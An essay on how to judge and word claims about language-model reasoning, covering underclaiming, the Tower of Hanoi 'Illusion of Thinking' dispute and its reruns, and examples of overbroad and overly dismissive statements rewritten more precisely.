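Careless claims that a model can't reason get less scrutiny than careless claims that it can. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman criticised researchers for citing the failures of old language systems as though they applied to much better new ones. He feared that critics would lose credibility, and that people who believed them would be unprepared for the harm that more capable systems could do. GPT-3's trouble with a scrambled alphabet could now be misused in the same way, because GPT-5.4 has little trouble with one.

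Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways in which anthropocentric bias leads people to dismiss a model unfairly. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested. For example, researchers can test grammar by asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by checking which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the probability test because it doesn't require them to state a judgement about grammar.

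Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In one study, people did better than language models at processing sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method can't be general if people don't use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a rule for the last digit. Whether this method is general depends on which sums it gets wrong, not on whether schools teach it.

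It is easy to attribute a model's failure to something other than its reasoning, so such explanations need testing too. Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-4's poor analogies to its poor counting, then let it use code to count. Its score rose, which gave their explanation some support. If removing the supposed obstacle makes no difference, the original failure counts as evidence against the model's reasoning ability.

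### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which makes the best-known negative claim about reasoning models. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that could gradually be made larger without changing the rules. The puzzle that attracted the most attention was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

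To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves $L(n)$ is therefore

$$L(n) = 2L(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and almost always failed with eight or more. The other reasoning models also failed beyond some size, and they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well within their output limits. Giving them the procedure in the prompt didn't help. In another puzzle, River Crossing, Claude failed with three pairs of people, a version that takes only 11 moves to solve.

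Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the failures on the design of the experiment. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution for 15 disks needs about 328,000 tokens, far above the output limits of 64,000 and 100,000 tokens that Lawsen considers. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one.

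Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop the impossible river crossings and every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks, but they kept their conclusion. The models had started to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the output length limit. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudge how much space they have. That could explain an answer that breaks off early, but it hardly explains an illegal move in the middle.

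The correct programs don't settle the question either, because the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model could write it from memory. Lawsen's finding that the models knew the procedure is compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that they could not carry it out for long.

Could the models have understood the procedure perfectly and merely slipped now and then? If every move is right with probability $p$, the chance of a flawless solution is $p^{2^n-1}$. With $p = 0.999$, it falls steeply:

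| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A sudden collapse therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the right method. But Claude's scores fell too fast to be explained by a steady rate of slips. If "nearly perfect" with five disks means 98%, a steady rate would still give about 85% with eight, and Claude scored close to zero. It must have made more mistakes per move as the tower grew, which a system that followed the procedure wouldn't be expected to do.

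### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, directly tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. This is good evidence that long answers were not the whole problem, though it comes from one model with ten trials at each size.

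The same model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four. A simple routine solves this version without any foresight. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so partners always stay together. Repeating this takes 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few solutions exist. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, so anyone who claims that models fail "complex" puzzles should explain what makes those puzzles complex.

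Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further and solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made a separate request for each move and discarded answers that looked suspect, such as badly formatted ones. It kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and there is one likely wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

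$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If each answer is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the errors to about one in 100 million, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. Without voting, the run would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. The models were fairly small and had no special training in reasoning. The result shows that such a model can be part of a system that solves a 20-disk tower, but not that the model can solve one by itself, since the researchers had divided the task into single moves and the voting removed the mistakes.

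In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Most models again failed beyond some level of difficulty, but their strengths differed. GPT-5 Pro was the best at satisfying logical formulas, while only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest scrambles of a Rubik's Cube. Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "brittle, heuristic reasoning strategies". They had assumed that real reasoning would get worse gradually and that a sudden fall would indicate heuristics. But they also give the formula for accumulated slips, which predicts a sudden fall even for a system with the right method. Their results describe those models in early 2026 and shouldn't be quoted as the limits of today's models.

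### Careful and careless wording

Some papers in this dispute are careful in one claim and careless in another. Shojaee and colleagues rightly admit that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They also suggest that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but an experiment on five models and four puzzles could not show that a barrier is fundamental. ITPro dropped the remaining caution and reported the paper under the heading "A huge blow for the 'reasoning' crowd".

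Lawsen made the opposite mistake when he concluded that the short programs demonstrated "intact reasoning capabilities", although he says in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for firm statistics.

Others limited their claims better. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw the study as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. Meyerson and colleagues wrote that whether the failures bear on "thinking" or "reasoning" is "outside the scope of this paper". They claimed only what they had measured, which was how many moves a system could make without an error.

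### Five sentences rewritten

The sentences below are invented, but people often write things like them. The first three are too broad.

The claim "AI can now reason like a mathematician" would be better written as "By October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had fully solved about 6% of roughly 4,000 problems that the company gave it." The new version includes the failures and drops the comparison with mathematicians, because nobody gave them the same problems and the same amount of time.

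The training experiments support a claim like "Reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, by 25.7 points in mathematics, 9.0 in logic and 3.8 on puzzles," rather than "Learning mathematics teaches a model to think." Naming the tests shows that some skill carried over but most of it didn't. Naming the model keeps readers from assuming that the result holds for much larger ones.

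The claim "GPT-6 Astra can work out any new situation" could be narrowed to "In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 55 unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games at high effort with OpenAI's adapter, and 54.8% with the standard harness." The situations it worked out were all games with fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize itself claimed only progress towards generalization.

The last two are too dismissive.

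A claim about a model's reasoning should name the models tested and give dates. "Language models can't reason by analogy, because they fail as soon as you change the alphabet" applies one old model's failure to all of them. A better version is "In a scrambled alphabet, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of problems right on four of six rules, but in November 2026 GPT-5.4 scored at least 97% on similar problems." A careful writer would add that the newer test used an alphabet that had been public for some time.

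A claim about a model's reasoning should be limited to what was measured. For example, "Reasoning models only give the illusion of thinking" could be replaced with "In 2025, without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost never with eight or more." The second sentence is no less critical of the model, but it is more useful to someone who needs a long procedure carried out exactly. That person would know to provide tools or checks.

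### Why a vague hedge doesn't help

Cautious writers often add words such as "may" and "some" to avoid overclaiming, but these words can make a claim impossible to test. No test result could disprove the sentence "GPT-5.4 may show some signs of reasoning", which would have been just as true of GPT-3 and perhaps of the General Problem Solver. Readers can't learn from it which problems the model can solve or how often it fails.

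The hedge also makes it unclear what the writer is unsure about. Here, the writer knows that GPT-5.4 got 97.3% of 600 problems right at a spacing of two letters, but not whether it would do as well in an alphabet that nobody had published. The writer could say, "I think there is a 70% chance that GPT-5.4 would score above 90% in a newly scrambled alphabet." Anyone with access to the model could then test that prediction by scrambling the letters.
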